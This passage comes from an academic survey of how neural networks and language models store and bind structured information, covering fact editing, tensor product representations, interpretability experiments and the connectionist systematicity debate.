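Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, argues that even if no separate part of a network represents a statement, it does not follow that the network's representation of it has no effects of its own. That would follow only if a representation had to be a separate part in order to have effects. Egan compares beliefs with genes. The gene for sickle-cell anaemia has a distinct role in genetics, but the chemical structure that realises it may have no distinct role in the laws of biochemistry, and nobody infers from this that the gene does not cause the disease. She suggests that the weights and training history may explain lasting beliefs, while the current activation pattern explains the belief in use at the time.

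This shows that separate beliefs are compatible with superposed storage, but not that any network has them. Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, set out to give an example of one that does. They attribute to Ramsey and colleagues the idea that if the units and connections that encode one representation are active, everything else encoded in those units and connections is active too. According to Egan, Forster and Saidel's counterexample is a very simple distributed network in which one can add or delete a single representation.

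In the linear associator, a stored association can be idle during a recall that uses every weight encoding it. With only k₁ and k₂ stored, recall from k₁ uses all eight weights, including the four in the second row, which come entirely from the second association. But that association contributes (k₁ · k₂) × (0, 1), which is zero. After the careless addition of k₃, the third association contributes (0.5, 0.5) to the same recall, so it is active. Subtracting its outer product would delete it and leave the others intact.

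A defender of Ramsey and colleagues could object that the outer products are the separate items here, and that they are not really distributed. Another difficulty is that one has to know what went into the matrix. Two associations could have produced the same eight numbers as the three, so the weights alone do not show how many things the network has stored or which of them is active. Network A also has nonlinear hidden units, so its output is not a sum of contributions from separate statements.

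The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports another reply, that Network A is too limited to support a conclusion about minds. It has no short-term memory and cannot keep two beliefs active at once, whereas a transformer can. If a prompt contains both of Clouseau's facts, a researcher can prevent later positions from attending to the sentence about the hotel and see whether the conclusion changes. This gives the question of which fact the model used a definite meaning, but only for facts in the prompt. Answering it for facts stored in the weights requires something like editing them.

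### What fact editing adds

The relevant test of separability is whether one can change a single fact in an existing network. ROME does this, though imperfectly, in a network with over a billion weights and no compartments for facts. Comparing Networks A and B is not a good test. Ramsey and colleagues trained the second network on a different set of statements and found widespread differences, but two training runs can end with different weights even on the same data.

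Budding takes such edits as preliminary evidence that language models have tacit knowledge, as the philosopher Martin Davies defines it. A system has explicit knowledge of a rule if it uses a stored statement of the rule, and merely conforms to the rule if its behaviour fits. A classifier that sorts cats from dogs may conform equally well to a rule about pointed ears and a rule about slit pupils. A system has tacit knowledge of a rule if it stores no statement of the rule but some structure in it produces the behaviour the rule describes, so that changing the structure should have predictable effects. Davies denied that networks had such structures. Budding argues that transformers can meet his conditions, and the Eiffel Tower edit is the kind of case that would count.

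But an edit can succeed without changing a stored belief. If edits to many different layers can each make a model place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin, the success of one is no evidence that the original fact was stored in that layer. The edit may add a new association that overrides the original later in the network without removing it. Meng and colleagues also acknowledge that their edits work in only one direction, so a model that places the Eiffel Tower in Berlin may still leave it out of a list of Berlin's landmarks, which a person who had changed their mind would not normally do.

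Fact editing therefore refutes the strong claim that superposed storage makes it meaningless to talk about changing a single fact. Ramsey and colleagues can still defend a weaker claim, because the stored items are less discrete than beliefs are supposed to be. We can measure how discrete a stored fact is by changing it and counting how many of its consequences change too and how many unrelated facts stay the same. So far, the results vary greatly with the fact, the model and the method.

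### Information that the senses do not supply

Even if facts are separable, weights may not represent them. Townsend allows that the pattern of connections may represent abstract properties of the task. But Freiesleben's coactivation condition requires a representing part to become active when what it represents is present, and a weight has the same value whatever the input. One could say that the weights only give the network a lasting ability to produce representations.

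A measure by Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, makes this contrast more precise. They hold that a representation must stand in for something that the senses do not currently supply. A digital camera's internal states correlate perfectly with the scene in front of it, but only because they copy what its sensor receives. Let E be the state of the environment, S the state of the sensors and M the internal state of the system. Their measure is

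R = I(E; M | S) = H(E | S) − H(E | S, M),

where H is uncertainty in bits. R is the amount by which the internal state reduces the uncertainty about the environment that remains once one knows the sensors. Suppose that an object is equally likely to be moving left or right and that the sensors currently give no clue. If an internal unit always records the direction correctly, R is 1 bit. If it is right nine times out of ten, R is about 0.53 bits, and in the remaining cases the unit misrepresents the direction. If it only copies the sensors, R is 0.

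Marstaller and colleagues applied the measure R to simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. The blocks fell diagonally, and each agent's four sensors had a gap in the middle, so a single sensor reading was often ambiguous and the agent had to combine information from different moments. Each agent had ten internal units. Some agents had artificial neural networks and others had networks of logic gates, and simulated evolution improved both over 10,000 generations. R rose along with performance in both types. Among the final networks, R correlated with performance for the logic-gate networks (0.55) but not significantly for the neural networks. Information about the blocks was usually spread over several units, and the internal states held more information about the situation two steps earlier than about the present one.

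R measures only the information an agent has recorded, so a high value does not prove that the agent uses it. Marstaller and colleagues therefore also measured how well the sensors alone predicted the agent's next movement. In the logic-gate networks, this prediction eventually got worse as performance improved, which suggests that the internal states had come to control more of the agent's movement.

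The measure R is 0 for the hidden layer of the pet classifier, because the photograph completely determines the layer's activations. The same holds for any network that simply turns its current input into an output. For a language model, R depends on what counts as the sensors. If they receive only the latest token, the attention cache can represent everything that came before, but if they receive the whole prompt, the activation patterns and the cache add no information to it and R is again 0.

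The weights of a single trained model also have an R of 0, because they never vary. R can capture the information in weights only if it is measured across different models. For example, half of a large group of models might learn from ordinary texts and half from texts that place the Eiffel Tower in Berlin. When all of them receive the same prompt, each model's weights carry information about which texts it learned from, which the prompt does not supply. Marstaller and colleagues, however, hold that evolution gives an agent the capacity to represent its environment, and that representations form only as the agent observes and acts.

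## How patterns are combined into structured representations

A language model's weights can store general facts about cats and dogs, but its activation patterns have to represent who is chasing whom in a sentence it has just received. Suppose that one pattern represents the whole sentence and, in line with the linear representation hypothesis, is the sum of the word vectors. Then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same pattern, because the order of addition makes no difference, and no later layer can distinguish them. For example, if cat is (1, 2) and dog is (3, 1), both sentences give (4, 3) plus the vector for "chase".

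The binding problem, which came up earlier with the two dots, also arises with 4 − 7 and 7 − 4, and with "if P, then Q" and "if Q, then P". A pattern that represents a structure has to record the structure's elements (fillers), the positions they occupy (roles), and which filler goes with which role.

Adding a vector for each role does not show which word has which role. Let subject be (1, 0) and object be (1, 1). Then cat + subject + dog + object is (6, 4), and so is dog + subject + cat + object. A network could instead have a separate feature for every pair of word and role, such as "cat as subject" and "cat as object". That would distinguish the sentences, but 50,000 words in 20 roles would need a million features. And unless the two features for "cat" were related, nothing the network learned about cats as subjects would apply to cats as objects.

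### Tensor products

The solution that Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, worked out is to multiply fillers by roles. For two vectors, the tensor product f ⊗ r is the outer product, with f_i r_j in row i and column j. The tensor product representation of a structure is the sum of these matrices over all its pairs:

T = Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i.

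Leaving out the verb, "cat as subject, dog as object" is

[ 1, 0 ; 2, 0 ] + [ 3, 3 ; 1, 1 ] = [ 4, 3 ; 3, 1 ],

and the swapped structure is

[ 3, 0 ; 1, 0 ] + [ 1, 1 ; 2, 2 ] = [ 4, 1 ; 3, 2 ].

The first column of both matrices is (4, 3), the sum of the two word vectors, because both role vectors begin with 1. The second column differs because only the object contributes to it.

Multiplying the matrix by an unbinding vector u gives the filler for a given role, if u is chosen so that u · r is 1 for that role and 0 for every other role. For the subject, u is (1, −1). The first matrix then gives (4 − 3, 3 − 1) = (1, 2), which is cat, and the swapped matrix gives (3, 1), which is dog. For the object, u is (0, 1).

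Exact unbinding requires the roles to be linearly independent, so no role vector can be a weighted sum of the others. If the verb had the role (0, 1), the object's role would equal the subject's plus the verb's, and "dog as object" would have the same matrix as "dog as both subject and verb". Three roles therefore need vectors of at least three numbers. A network can still represent structures that exceed its capacity, but the fillers it returns become less and less accurate, which Smolensky calls graceful saturation.

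The arithmetic is the same as in the linear associator, with roles as keys and fillers as values, but this matrix consists of activations instead of weights. Multiplying it by the subject role's own vector, as the linear associator would, returns (4, 3), which is cat plus interference from dog. Multiplying by the unbinding vector instead returns cat without the interference.

Most earlier ways of representing structure in networks are special cases of the tensor product representation. NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce written English, received seven letters at a time through seven groups of input units, each with one unit for each possible letter. This is a tensor product representation in which the roles are (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …) and so on, so each role has its own block of units. With distributed roles, every unit can take part in representing every element of the structure.

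A structure can also fill a role in a larger one. In "birds know that cats chase dogs", the matrix for "cats chase dogs" fills the object role of "know". Binding a 2 × 2 matrix to a role vector of two numbers gives eight numbers, and another level of nesting gives 16. With vectors of realistic length, the representation soon becomes unmanageably large.

### Holographic representations

Tony Plate's holographic reduced representations, from 1991, keep the size fixed. They bind a filler to a role by circular convolution,

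(f ⊛ r)_k = Σ_j f_j r_(k−j),

where the index k − j wraps round to the end of the vector when it becomes negative. This adds up the entries of the tensor product along its diagonals, so two vectors of n numbers produce another vector of n numbers. The matrix [ 4, 3 ; 3, 1 ] becomes (4 + 1, 3 + 3) = (5, 6), and the swapped matrix becomes (6, 4). Two numbers are enough to tell these structures apart.

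The recovered vectors are noisy. Reversing the operation for the subject's role gives (5, 6) instead of (1, 2), so the result has to be compared with the known words to find the closest. Its cosine is 0.97 with cat and 0.85 with dog, which correctly identifies the subject as cat. The same procedure gives (11, 11) for the object, which is wrongly identified as cat too. Vectors of two numbers are far too short for this method. With random vectors of several hundred or several thousand numbers, most of the interference cancels, and the closest match is usually right if the structure has few elements. When fillers and roles have 1,000 numbers each, a tensor product needs a million numbers, while a holographic representation needs 1,000 at any depth of nesting.

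### Fitting the equation to a trained network

Tensor products began as a proposal about how someone could design a network. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, a group that includes Smolensky, tested whether ordinary networks come to use them through training alone. Their method, DISCOVER, begins by recording the vector E that a trained network produces for each of many inputs. The researchers choose a set of roles and fit the equation

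E ≈ W(Σ_i f_i ⊗ r_i) + b.

Training adjusts the filler vectors, the role vectors, the matrix W and the constant vector b to minimise the squared error. W turns the tensor product into a vector of the same length as E, and can also rotate and stretch it, so E may have this structure even if it looks like a meaningless list of numbers. The researchers then replace E with the equation's output as the input to the rest of the network. The approximation accuracy is the proportion of new inputs for which the network's whole output is still correct.

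The equation is quite restrictive. For example, if roles are positions counted from the left, the vector for Q M Z minus the vector for Q S plus the vector for V S must equal the vector for V M Z. There is no reason to expect the vectors in an arbitrary network to satisfy such constraints.

The equation also covers holographic representations, because circular convolution only sums entries of the tensor product, and W can do the same. According to McCoy and colleagues, it covers all the major schemes of this kind. A good fit therefore supports the general idea that the network multiplies fillers by roles and adds the results, but it does not show which scheme the network uses.

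McCoy and colleagues first studied small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of one to six letters. They used four architectures: a multi-layer perceptron (a plain stack of layers), a recurrent network (which reads one letter at a time) and two kinds of transformer. They studied ten networks for each combination of architecture and task, 120 in total, and all of them performed their tasks almost perfectly.

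They compared five sets of roles. In the list Q M Z C, the role of M could be "second", "third from the end", both together, "between Q and Z", or "present", which ignores order. The role that combines both positions, which they call bidirectional, worked for every architecture and task. Its average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for transformers that had to pass a reversed list through a single vector, and above 99 per cent in the other 11 cases.

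The equation's flexibility alone doesn't seem to explain the good fits, because some sets of roles fit poorly. Roles based on neighbouring letters did worse than bidirectional roles, even though there were 729 of them and only 21 bidirectional ones. Counting positions from the left generally suited networks that copied, and counting from the right suited networks that reversed, although both schemes have the same number of adjustable parameters. Ignoring order always gave a poor approximation, except for additional networks trained to sort letters alphabetically, a task in which the original order doesn't matter.

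### Seven language models

A language model has no single vector for a sentence, so McCoy and colleagues used the vector at the full stop, the earliest position at which the model has received every word. They examined it at five depths in seven models: Gemma-3-27b, GPT-2-XL, GPT-OSS-20b, Pythia-12b, Qwen3-14b, OLMo-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8b. To check that this vector contains the sentence, they trained a separate decoder to reconstruct the words from it. The decoder always correctly reconstructed sentences such as "The spy helped the poet". It usually reproduced without error more than 85 per cent of lists of three to five nouns and more than half of a set of more complicated sentences.

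When the decoder received the equation's output instead of the model's own vectors, it was again always right for the simple sentences, using subject, verb and object as the roles. For lists, it did about as well with bidirectional roles as with the model's own vectors. It did much worse when the preceding word was the role, even though this provided 301 roles instead of 12. For complicated sentences, it also did better with bidirectional roles than with grammatical ones, which suggests that the vector at the full stop records word order more than syntax.

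For the complicated sentences, the decoder often did better with the equation's output than with the vectors it was trained on. In the middle layer of GPT-OSS, its accuracy rose from 71 to 96 per cent. McCoy and colleagues conclude that the model implements the structure imperfectly and that the equation provides a clean version of it. They say this supports Smolensky's view that networks only approximate symbolic systems. However, the equation computes its vector from the words and their positions, which the researchers supply. It can therefore restore information that the model had lost, so a high score does not show how much of the sentence the model retained. The experiment also does not show that the model uses the structure, because the researchers trained a separate decoder to read the vectors.

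### Arithmetic, logic, code and language

The main experiment addressed the question of use by putting the approximations back into the language model. It covered only GPT-OSS, partly because this model took over 3,000 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. There were six tasks in four domains: solving arithmetic problems such as 7 + −6 × 3, solving syllogisms, predicting the output of short Python programs, and three English rewriting tasks, which were turning active sentences into passive ones, past tense into present, and statements into questions. GPT-OSS solved 76 per cent of the syllogisms, 94 per cent of the passives and over 96 per cent of each of the others.

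For each task, McCoy and colleagues fitted one equation per layer, then replaced the input vectors at every layer and position except those for the wording that all prompts shared. In all six tasks, the best roles were specific to the task, such as "adjective of the object" or "second letter of the list stored in x", and each position was assumed to represent all the earlier words as well as its own. With these roles, accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unaltered model's. Roles that assigned each position only its own word did worse, so a position seems to combine several pairs of fillers and roles.

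The best scheme also had the most roles in five of the six tasks, which could have given it an advantage. McCoy and colleagues argue that the extra roles do not explain its success, and the earlier failures of schemes with many roles support their argument.

The equation replaces only the encoding of the input. Each pair contributes the same vector whatever the other fillers are, so the sum cannot also contain the product of two numbers as a feature. GPT-OSS still has to do the multiplication after the substitution.

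### Moving one word

If the sum really consists of separate parts, it should be possible to change one part and leave the others alone. In a method that Soulos and colleagues introduced in 2020, called constituent surgery, one subtracts the contribution of one pair and adds that of another. To turn "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" into "the doctor helped the clever lawyer", the change is

−W(clever ⊗ subject adjective) + W(clever ⊗ object adjective).

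The word stays the same and only its role changes. Because every position also represents earlier words, McCoy and colleagues had to make corresponding changes across many positions and layers. GPT-OSS then completed its task as if it had received the rearranged sentence.

Across 31 types of edit, the model gave the intended answer 90.3 per cent of the time on average. Edits like replacing 3 with 8 in −2 + 3 × −4, which should change the answer from −14 to −34, worked 97.8 per cent of the time. In the tense task, moving an adjective from the object to the subject worked in 98.0 per cent of cases, moving a relative clause in 95.8 per cent, and moving a prepositional phrase in 89.2 per cent.

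McCoy and colleagues also tried changing only the vectors at the word in question. This worked almost as well for replacing one word or number with another, but much less well for moving something to a new role. GPT-OSS therefore seems to represent a word's identity fairly locally and its place in the structure across many positions. In another control, edits usually succeeded when they followed the sentence's grammatical structure and usually failed when they followed only its word order.

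### Unseen pairings of filler and role

None of these results rules out the million separate features, because an equation with enough adjustable numbers can give "cat as subject" and "cat as object" unrelated vectors. McCoy and colleagues acknowledge this and test for it by leaving some pairs out when they fit the equation. For instance, they might leave out C in third place but include C in other places and other letters in third place. The equation can then predict the missing vector if the network combines letters and places in a consistent way, but not if each pair is an independent feature.

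They compare the results with a generous estimate of how often guessing would succeed. If a list contains three unfamiliar pairs, they assume that the other letters are in the right places and only the order of these three is unknown. There are 3! = 6 possible orders, so guessing would succeed one time in six. For n unfamiliar pairs, the chance is 1/n!.

DISCOVER did clearly better than this for the full-stop vectors of all seven language models and for all the letter networks except the interleaving transformers. It also did better for GPT-OSS on every task except arithmetic. As a check, the researchers ran the same test on networks whose encoding they had designed themselves, and it succeeded or failed as it should. These results are the best evidence in the study that the networks bind fillers to roles rather than simply storing a long list of pairs. The evidence concerns pairs that were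 in the networks' training data, since they were withheld only from the equation. Whether a network can handle a pairing absent from its own training is part of the older dispute about systematicity.

### One equation behind several methods

If activation patterns have this form, that should explain why other methods of analysing them work. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (Zhang and McCoy, 2026) derives four such methods from the equation and tests each derivation.

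The first tests used small recurrent networks that copied or reversed sequences of six numbers. When the equation's output replaced their activations, the networks were right 99.97 per cent of the time on average. R², the share of the variance in the activations that the equation reproduces, averaged 0.94. One network that reversed sequences had an R² of only 0.83, but its output was still always correct after the substitution, so the part of its activity that the equation missed made no difference to the task.

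They then used all 29,645 sentences of the form "the actor will see the chef" made from 77 occupations and five verbs. R² was between 0.90 and 0.94 for three embedding models, which are trained to produce one vector per text. R² was lower for the full-stop vectors of three language models, at 0.64 for OLMo-2-13B, 0.71 for Qwen3-8B and 0.74 for GPT-OSS-20B.

**Analogies.** Researchers have long known that differences between vectors can be meaningful, as when king minus man plus woman comes out near queen. In the cat and dog example, changing the subject from cat to dog adds

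(dog − cat) ⊗ subject = [ 2, 0 ; −1, 0 ],

whatever the object is. Two pairs of sentences that differ by the same substitution must therefore differ by the same vector. Zhang and McCoy computed such differences from the fitted equation, and these completed analogies at least as accurately as differences between actual activation patterns.

**Linear probes.** A probe for the subject must undo W, apply the unbinding vector and compare the result with each known word. All three steps are linear, so they combine into one set of weights. In the example, unbinding the subject gives (1, 2). Its dot product is 5 with both cat and dog, but dividing by the lengths of the word vectors gives 2.24 for cat and 1.58 for dog, so the probe outputs "cat". Probes built this way needed no training of their own and mostly came close to trained ones. They also shared the trained probes' weaknesses. For the first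 position in one type of network that reversed sequences, the trained probe was right 58.7 per cent of the time and the constructed one 57.3 per cent. The network's own decoder did not have this difficulty, so the information was present.

**Sparse autoencoders.** The equation also supplies a reading direction for each pair, such as "doctor as subject". Using these directions as an encoder gives an autoencoder with 159 latents, one for each of 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs. It reproduced 96 per cent of the variance on average, slightly less than trained autoencoders. An ordinary dictionary would list "doctor as subject" and "doctor as object" as unrelated latents, omitting the filler they share if the equation is right.

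**Activation patching** copies activations from one run of a model into another, and Meng and colleagues used it to trace facts. Zhang and McCoy gave models a sentence such as "the actor will see the student" and had them complete its passive version, where the right answer was "actor". Copying activations from a run about a linguist can change the answer to "linguist". According to the equation, the two activations differ by W((linguist − actor) ⊗ subject), so one can add this difference to the original activation without a second run. In all three language models, the effects of adding it correlated with those of ordinary patching at above 0.999 across layers and positions.

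### Templates, chosen roles and unexplained variance

The derivations show that the four methods are compatible with one structure, but they are not four independent confirmations of it, because all four use the same fitted equation. Some also need less than the full tensor product. For example, analogies of this kind would also work if every pair had its own unrelated vector, as long as the vectors were added together.

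High R² values for sentences also show only that the contributions of the three words add up, not that the model multiplies fillers by roles. This is because Zhang and McCoy gave each of the 82 words a filler vector of at least 128 numbers, which is enough for the equation to assign any vector to each pair of filler and role. Their tests on pairs left out when fitting the equation are more informative. For sentences with one of these unfamiliar pairs, the average R² of the embedding models was 0.95, compared with 0.97 for other new sentences, though part of that high score comes from the familiar words in each sentence. On the number sequences, where the decoder had to get everything right, average accuracy was 94 per cent, but as low as 82 per cent for one type of network.

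The equation leaves 36 per cent of the variance in OLMo's activations unexplained. The sentences differed in only three words, so apart from imperfect fitting, this remainder must come from the words changing one another's contributions, which a sum of separate pairs cannot express. The autoencoder built from the same equation reproduced 98 per cent of the variance because it computes the strength of each latent from the actual activation. This suggests that most of the variation lies along directions the equation identifies, but in amounts it does not predict.

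Edits and patches can succeed despite this because they add a calculated difference to a real activation pattern, leaving in place everything the equation does not explain. Replacing the whole pattern is a harder test, which GPT-OSS passed on six tasks.

Those tasks were simple enough that, as McCoy and colleagues note, a short program could do each of them perfectly. The sentences came from templates or small grammars, and the researchers chose the roles by hand. Soulos and colleagues have shown that a program can learn the roles for smaller networks, but ordinary prose has no agreed list of roles to check the result against. The equation also describes only the finished pattern. A standard transformer has no operation that computes tensor products, and McCoy and colleagues do not claim to know how it produces something so similar.

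### Binding by identity vectors or by order

Other researchers explain binding in language models without tensor products. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) found that every sufficiently large model in the Pythia and LLaMA families attaches ID vectors of the kind described earlier. If a prompt describes a green square and a blue circle, "green" and "square" would share one ID vector, and "blue" and "circle" another. These vectors form a continuous space, and the model has more difficulty distinguishing vectors that are closer together.

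Adding labels can work here, even though adding roles failed for cats and dogs. "Green" and "square" are at different positions, each with its own vector, so attention can select the position with the matching label, and nothing has to be recovered from a single sum. The problem that tensor products solve arises only when a model puts several pairs into one vector, as it does at the full stop.

The most common explanation is that a model uses order to track which items belong together. To answer "Who loves pie?" after "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", it would work out that pie is in the second clause and then retrieve the person from that clause. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested this explanation on nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that it holds mainly for short lists.

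Researchers designed pairs of prompts for which different mechanisms would produce different answers. In the original prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the other prompt, Ann comes second and loves pie, and the question is about Ann. The researchers copied the vector at the last token of this second prompt into the model's run on the original prompt. If the vector encodes "second clause", the model should answer "jam". If it encodes "the item paired with Ann", the model should answer "ale". If it points directly to the word "pie", the model should answer "pie".

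With 20 clauses, order almost entirely determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour, and the models relied more on the other two mechanisms. Many of the remaining answers there came from neighbouring clauses, which suggests that position was represented only roughly. The direct pointer is needed because attention only looks backwards. In "Tim loves tea", the position of "Tim" cannot receive any information about tea, so a model asked who loves tea cannot find Tim by looking for a position that mentions tea. A model of all three mechanisms predicted the probabilities of the next token with 95 per cent agreement.

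These findings conflict with tensor products less than they first seem to. "Second clause" is itself a role, and Smolensky allowed a filler to serve as a role for something else, which is close to storing "ale" under "Ann". The accounts do differ about what a role is, since "object adjective" is defined by grammar and an identity vector or a place in a list is not. GPT-OSS edits that followed word order alone failed, which is evidence against a purely positional account of those sentences. But the full-stop vectors fitted word order better than grammar, and the mixture in long lists changes with position, so a single model may well use different kinds of role for different tasks. One could test this by giving a model a long list of clauses with varied grammar and separately changing a word's grammatical role, its place in the list and its label.

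## Whether networks operate on the structure of their representations

A pattern of activity can record which word is the subject and which is the object even if none of the network's operations depend on that information. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) that networks have no operations that depend on such structure unless they implement a symbol system.

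### The argument from systematicity

Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, and they hold that human thought is systematic throughout.

Symbol systems can explain this because the two thoughts consist of the same symbols in different arrangements, and the system's rules apply to arrangements. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe a machine that writes expressions on a tape. Whenever an expression of the form P&Q appears, the machine writes P. The machine uses the same rule to derive A from A&B and "A or B or C" from (A or B or C)&(D or E or F).

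Fodor and Pylyshyn's example of a network that infers A from A&B has a node labelled "A&B", a node labelled "A", and a connection from the first to the second. The label "A&B" contains an "A", but the node has no part that stands for A, and changing the labels would not change what the network does. Each inference needs its own connection, so a network that infers A from A&B but not C from C&D is as easy to build as one that makes both inferences. Fodor and Pylyshyn add that replacing each node with a pattern over many units makes no difference, because a pattern can have many parts without any of them meaning anything.

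*Systematicity redux* states the resulting dilemma. Connectionism is inadequate as a theory of the mind if it cannot explain systematicity, but if it explains systematicity by implementing a symbolic language of thought, it is not an alternative to the language-of-thought theory.

Chalmers (1993), in *Connectionism and compositionality*, objects that the argument against distributed networks, if sound, would also rule out networks that implement Turing machines, since it makes no exception for them. Yet everyone agrees that such networks are possible and that a Turing machine can operate on structured expressions. One could repair the argument by adding the premise that only systems with symbolic constituents can handle structure, but that is the point in dispute. Chalmers thinks the mistake is treating a distributed pattern as a spread-out node. A node ties a concept to one place, whereas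 the pattern for a concept can change with the concept's position in a larger structure.

### Parts that are recoverable but absent

Smolensky's tensor products work in this way, and a fixed operation recovers the filler of any role. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990), Fodor and Brian McLaughlin replied that a constituent does not have effects just because it can be recovered. The symbol "P" is physically present on a classical machine's tape whenever "P&Q" is, so the machine can react to it. In a sum of tensor products, no group of units need hold the pattern for "cat". The pattern can be computed from the sum, but until then it does not exist and cannot affect anything.

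Tim van Gelder, in *Compositionality* (1990), distinguished two ways in which a representation can have parts. In a concatenative scheme, such as written English, the whole contains its parts. In a functional scheme it need not, provided that general and reliable procedures exist for building the whole from its parts and for getting the parts back. Gödel numbering, which encodes an expression as a single number, is functional in this sense. To encode the list 3, 1, 2, one raises the first three prime numbers to these powers and multiplies the results:

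2³ × 3¹ × 5² = 600.

The list does not appear in the numeral 600, but factorising 600 recovers it. Multiplying by 3 adds one to the second entry of any list encoded this way, without any need to factorise, so 600 becomes 1,800, which encodes 3, 2, 2.

A network can do the same with tensor products. Let cat be (1, 2) and dog be (3, 1), as before, but let the subject role be (2, 1) and the object role (1, 2). "Cat as subject, dog as object" is then

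[ 2, 1 ; 4, 2 ] + [ 3, 6 ; 1, 2 ] = [ 5, 7 ; 5, 4 ],

and the structure with the roles reversed is [ 7, 5 ; 4, 5 ]. Exchanging the two columns turns one matrix into the other. This works for any two words, and the patterns for "cat" and "dog" do not appear at any stage. Fodor and McLaughlin are right that the constituents are absent, but the operation does not need them. The whole pattern is the cause, and it varies with its constituents in a regular way that a fixed operation can exploit.

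Fodor and McLaughlin anticipated a reply along these lines. In a passage that Chalmers quotes, they concede that Smolensky could wire a network so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent bRa, but they add that he could equally well wire one so that it can represent aRb if and only if it can represent zSq. They think systematicity is a law of human thought, so a theory has to explain why it must occur, not just how it could.

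Chalmers answers that differently wired brains might not be systematic either, and that this does not stop human systematicity from being a law. The relevant question is whether systems of the right kind reliably develop under normal conditions, and he admits that connectionists had no account of development that could answer it. The philosopher Kenneth Aizawa has pointed out that symbolic theories have a similar gap. A grammar can include a rule for "John loves Mary" without one for "Mary loves John", so having symbols does not guarantee systematicity. For artificial networks, experiments can at least show what training produces.

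### Turning one compressed sentence into another

Pollack reported an early experiment of this kind in *Implications of Recursive Distributed Representations* (1988). His recursive auto-associative memory, or RAAM, compresses a tree into a fixed number of units. A compressor combines the patterns for the branches that meet at one point into a single pattern the same size as each of them. A reconstructor turns that pattern back into the branches. Training adjusts both networks together until the reconstructor's output matches the compressor's input. To encode "Pat knew John loved Mary", the compressor first combines the patterns for "loved", "John" and "Mary", then combines the result with the patterns for "knew" and "Pat".

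One of Pollack's RAAMs encoded each such tree as 16 numbers, including all 16 statements of the form "X loved Y" that four names allow. He then trained a separate network with eight hidden units to turn the pattern for "X loved Y" into the pattern for "Y loved X". After training on 12 of the 16 cases, it converted the other four correctly. This is the same exchange of roles as swapping the columns, but the network learned it. But four test cases are very few, and RAAMs had limited capacity. A smaller one, trained on seven trees, could represent only 32 new ones.

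Chalmers first published a larger test in 1990. With five names or verbs available for each position, there were 125 active sentences like "John loves Michael" and 125 passive ones like "Michael is loved by John". A RAAM learned to encode each of the 250 sentences as 13 numbers. Chalmers then trained a second network, also with 13 hidden units, on 75 pairs to turn the encoding of an active sentence into the encoding of its passive. The passive sentences had a more deeply nested structure, so the task required more than exchanging two words. When he tested the network on the other 50 pairs, every output decoded to the correct passive sentence. A network trained in the opposite direction did equally well.

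If the network had only memorised the 75 pairs, it should have done no better than chance on the rest. It also received no separate patterns for the words. It could still have extracted some compressed version of them in its hidden layer, although that layer's 13 units are too few to hold three 13-unit word patterns side by side.

To reach the fourth element of a list, a program in a language like LISP has to remove the first three, whereas a network can act on the whole pattern representing the list in one step. Blank, Meeden and Marshall (1991) call such operations holistic in *Exploring the Symbolic/Subsymbolic Continuum*. *Recursive Auto-Associative Memory (RAAM)*, a summary of work with RAAM networks, describes one that had to output all the words of an encoded sentence at once. It got every word right in 81 per cent of 50 sentences on which it had not been trained. When it made a mistake,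 it usually replaced a noun with another noun or a verb with another verb, so the word's grammatical type was easier to read from the pattern than its identity. A symbolic program that found the right place in the list would not make this kind of mistake.

### Keeping track of clauses

Pollack and Chalmers gave their networks trees that already showed how the words were grouped. In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) trained a network on sequences of words with no grouping marked. At each step, the network received one word and a copy of its 70 hidden activations from the previous step, and had to predict the next word. The vocabulary had 23 items, each with its own input unit, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or a plural.

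The sentences could contain relative clauses, which could themselves contain relative clauses. In "boys who Mary chases feed cats", "feed" has to agree with "boys" and not with "Mary", and "chases" takes no object after it because "boys" is already its object. The network could not learn the task when trained on the full range of sentences from the start. Elman therefore trained it in four phases, each with five passes through 10,000 sentences, and raised the proportion of complex sentences from zero to 25, 50 and finally 75 per cent.

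The next word is rarely certain, so Elman compared the network's predictions on new sentences with the actual probabilities of each word. Its error was 0.177, compared with 1.92 for activating all words equally. The average cosine between the predictions and the probabilities was 0.852, where 1 is a perfect score. After "boys who Mary chases", the network correctly predicted that the main verb would come next.

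To see how the network did this, Elman looked for the directions along which its hidden patterns varied most. Sentences with singular and plural subjects differed along one of these directions, and the difference lasted through the relative clause until the main verb. Along two others, a relative clause traced nearly the same path as a main clause but in a slightly different region, and each further clause shifted the path again. These distinctions blurred after about three levels of nesting. A symbolic program with enough memory has no such limit, though people also struggle with deeply nested sentences. Elman observed the patterns without changing them, so his evidence that the network used these directions is indirect.

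### New combinations, new positions and new words

In all three experiments, the test items were new combinations of familiar words. Chalmers used 75 of his 125 sentences for training, so each name would have appeared in each of its positions about 15 times. In 1994 Robert Hadley proposed a stricter test, which he called strong systematicity. To pass it, a network must handle a word in a grammatical position it never occupied during training, as a person can after hearing a new name used only as a subject. Hadley examined six models, including those of Pollack, Chalmers and Elman, and concluded that none had clearly passed. Niklasson and van Gelder, in *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), also found it generally unclear whether the existing models met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge.

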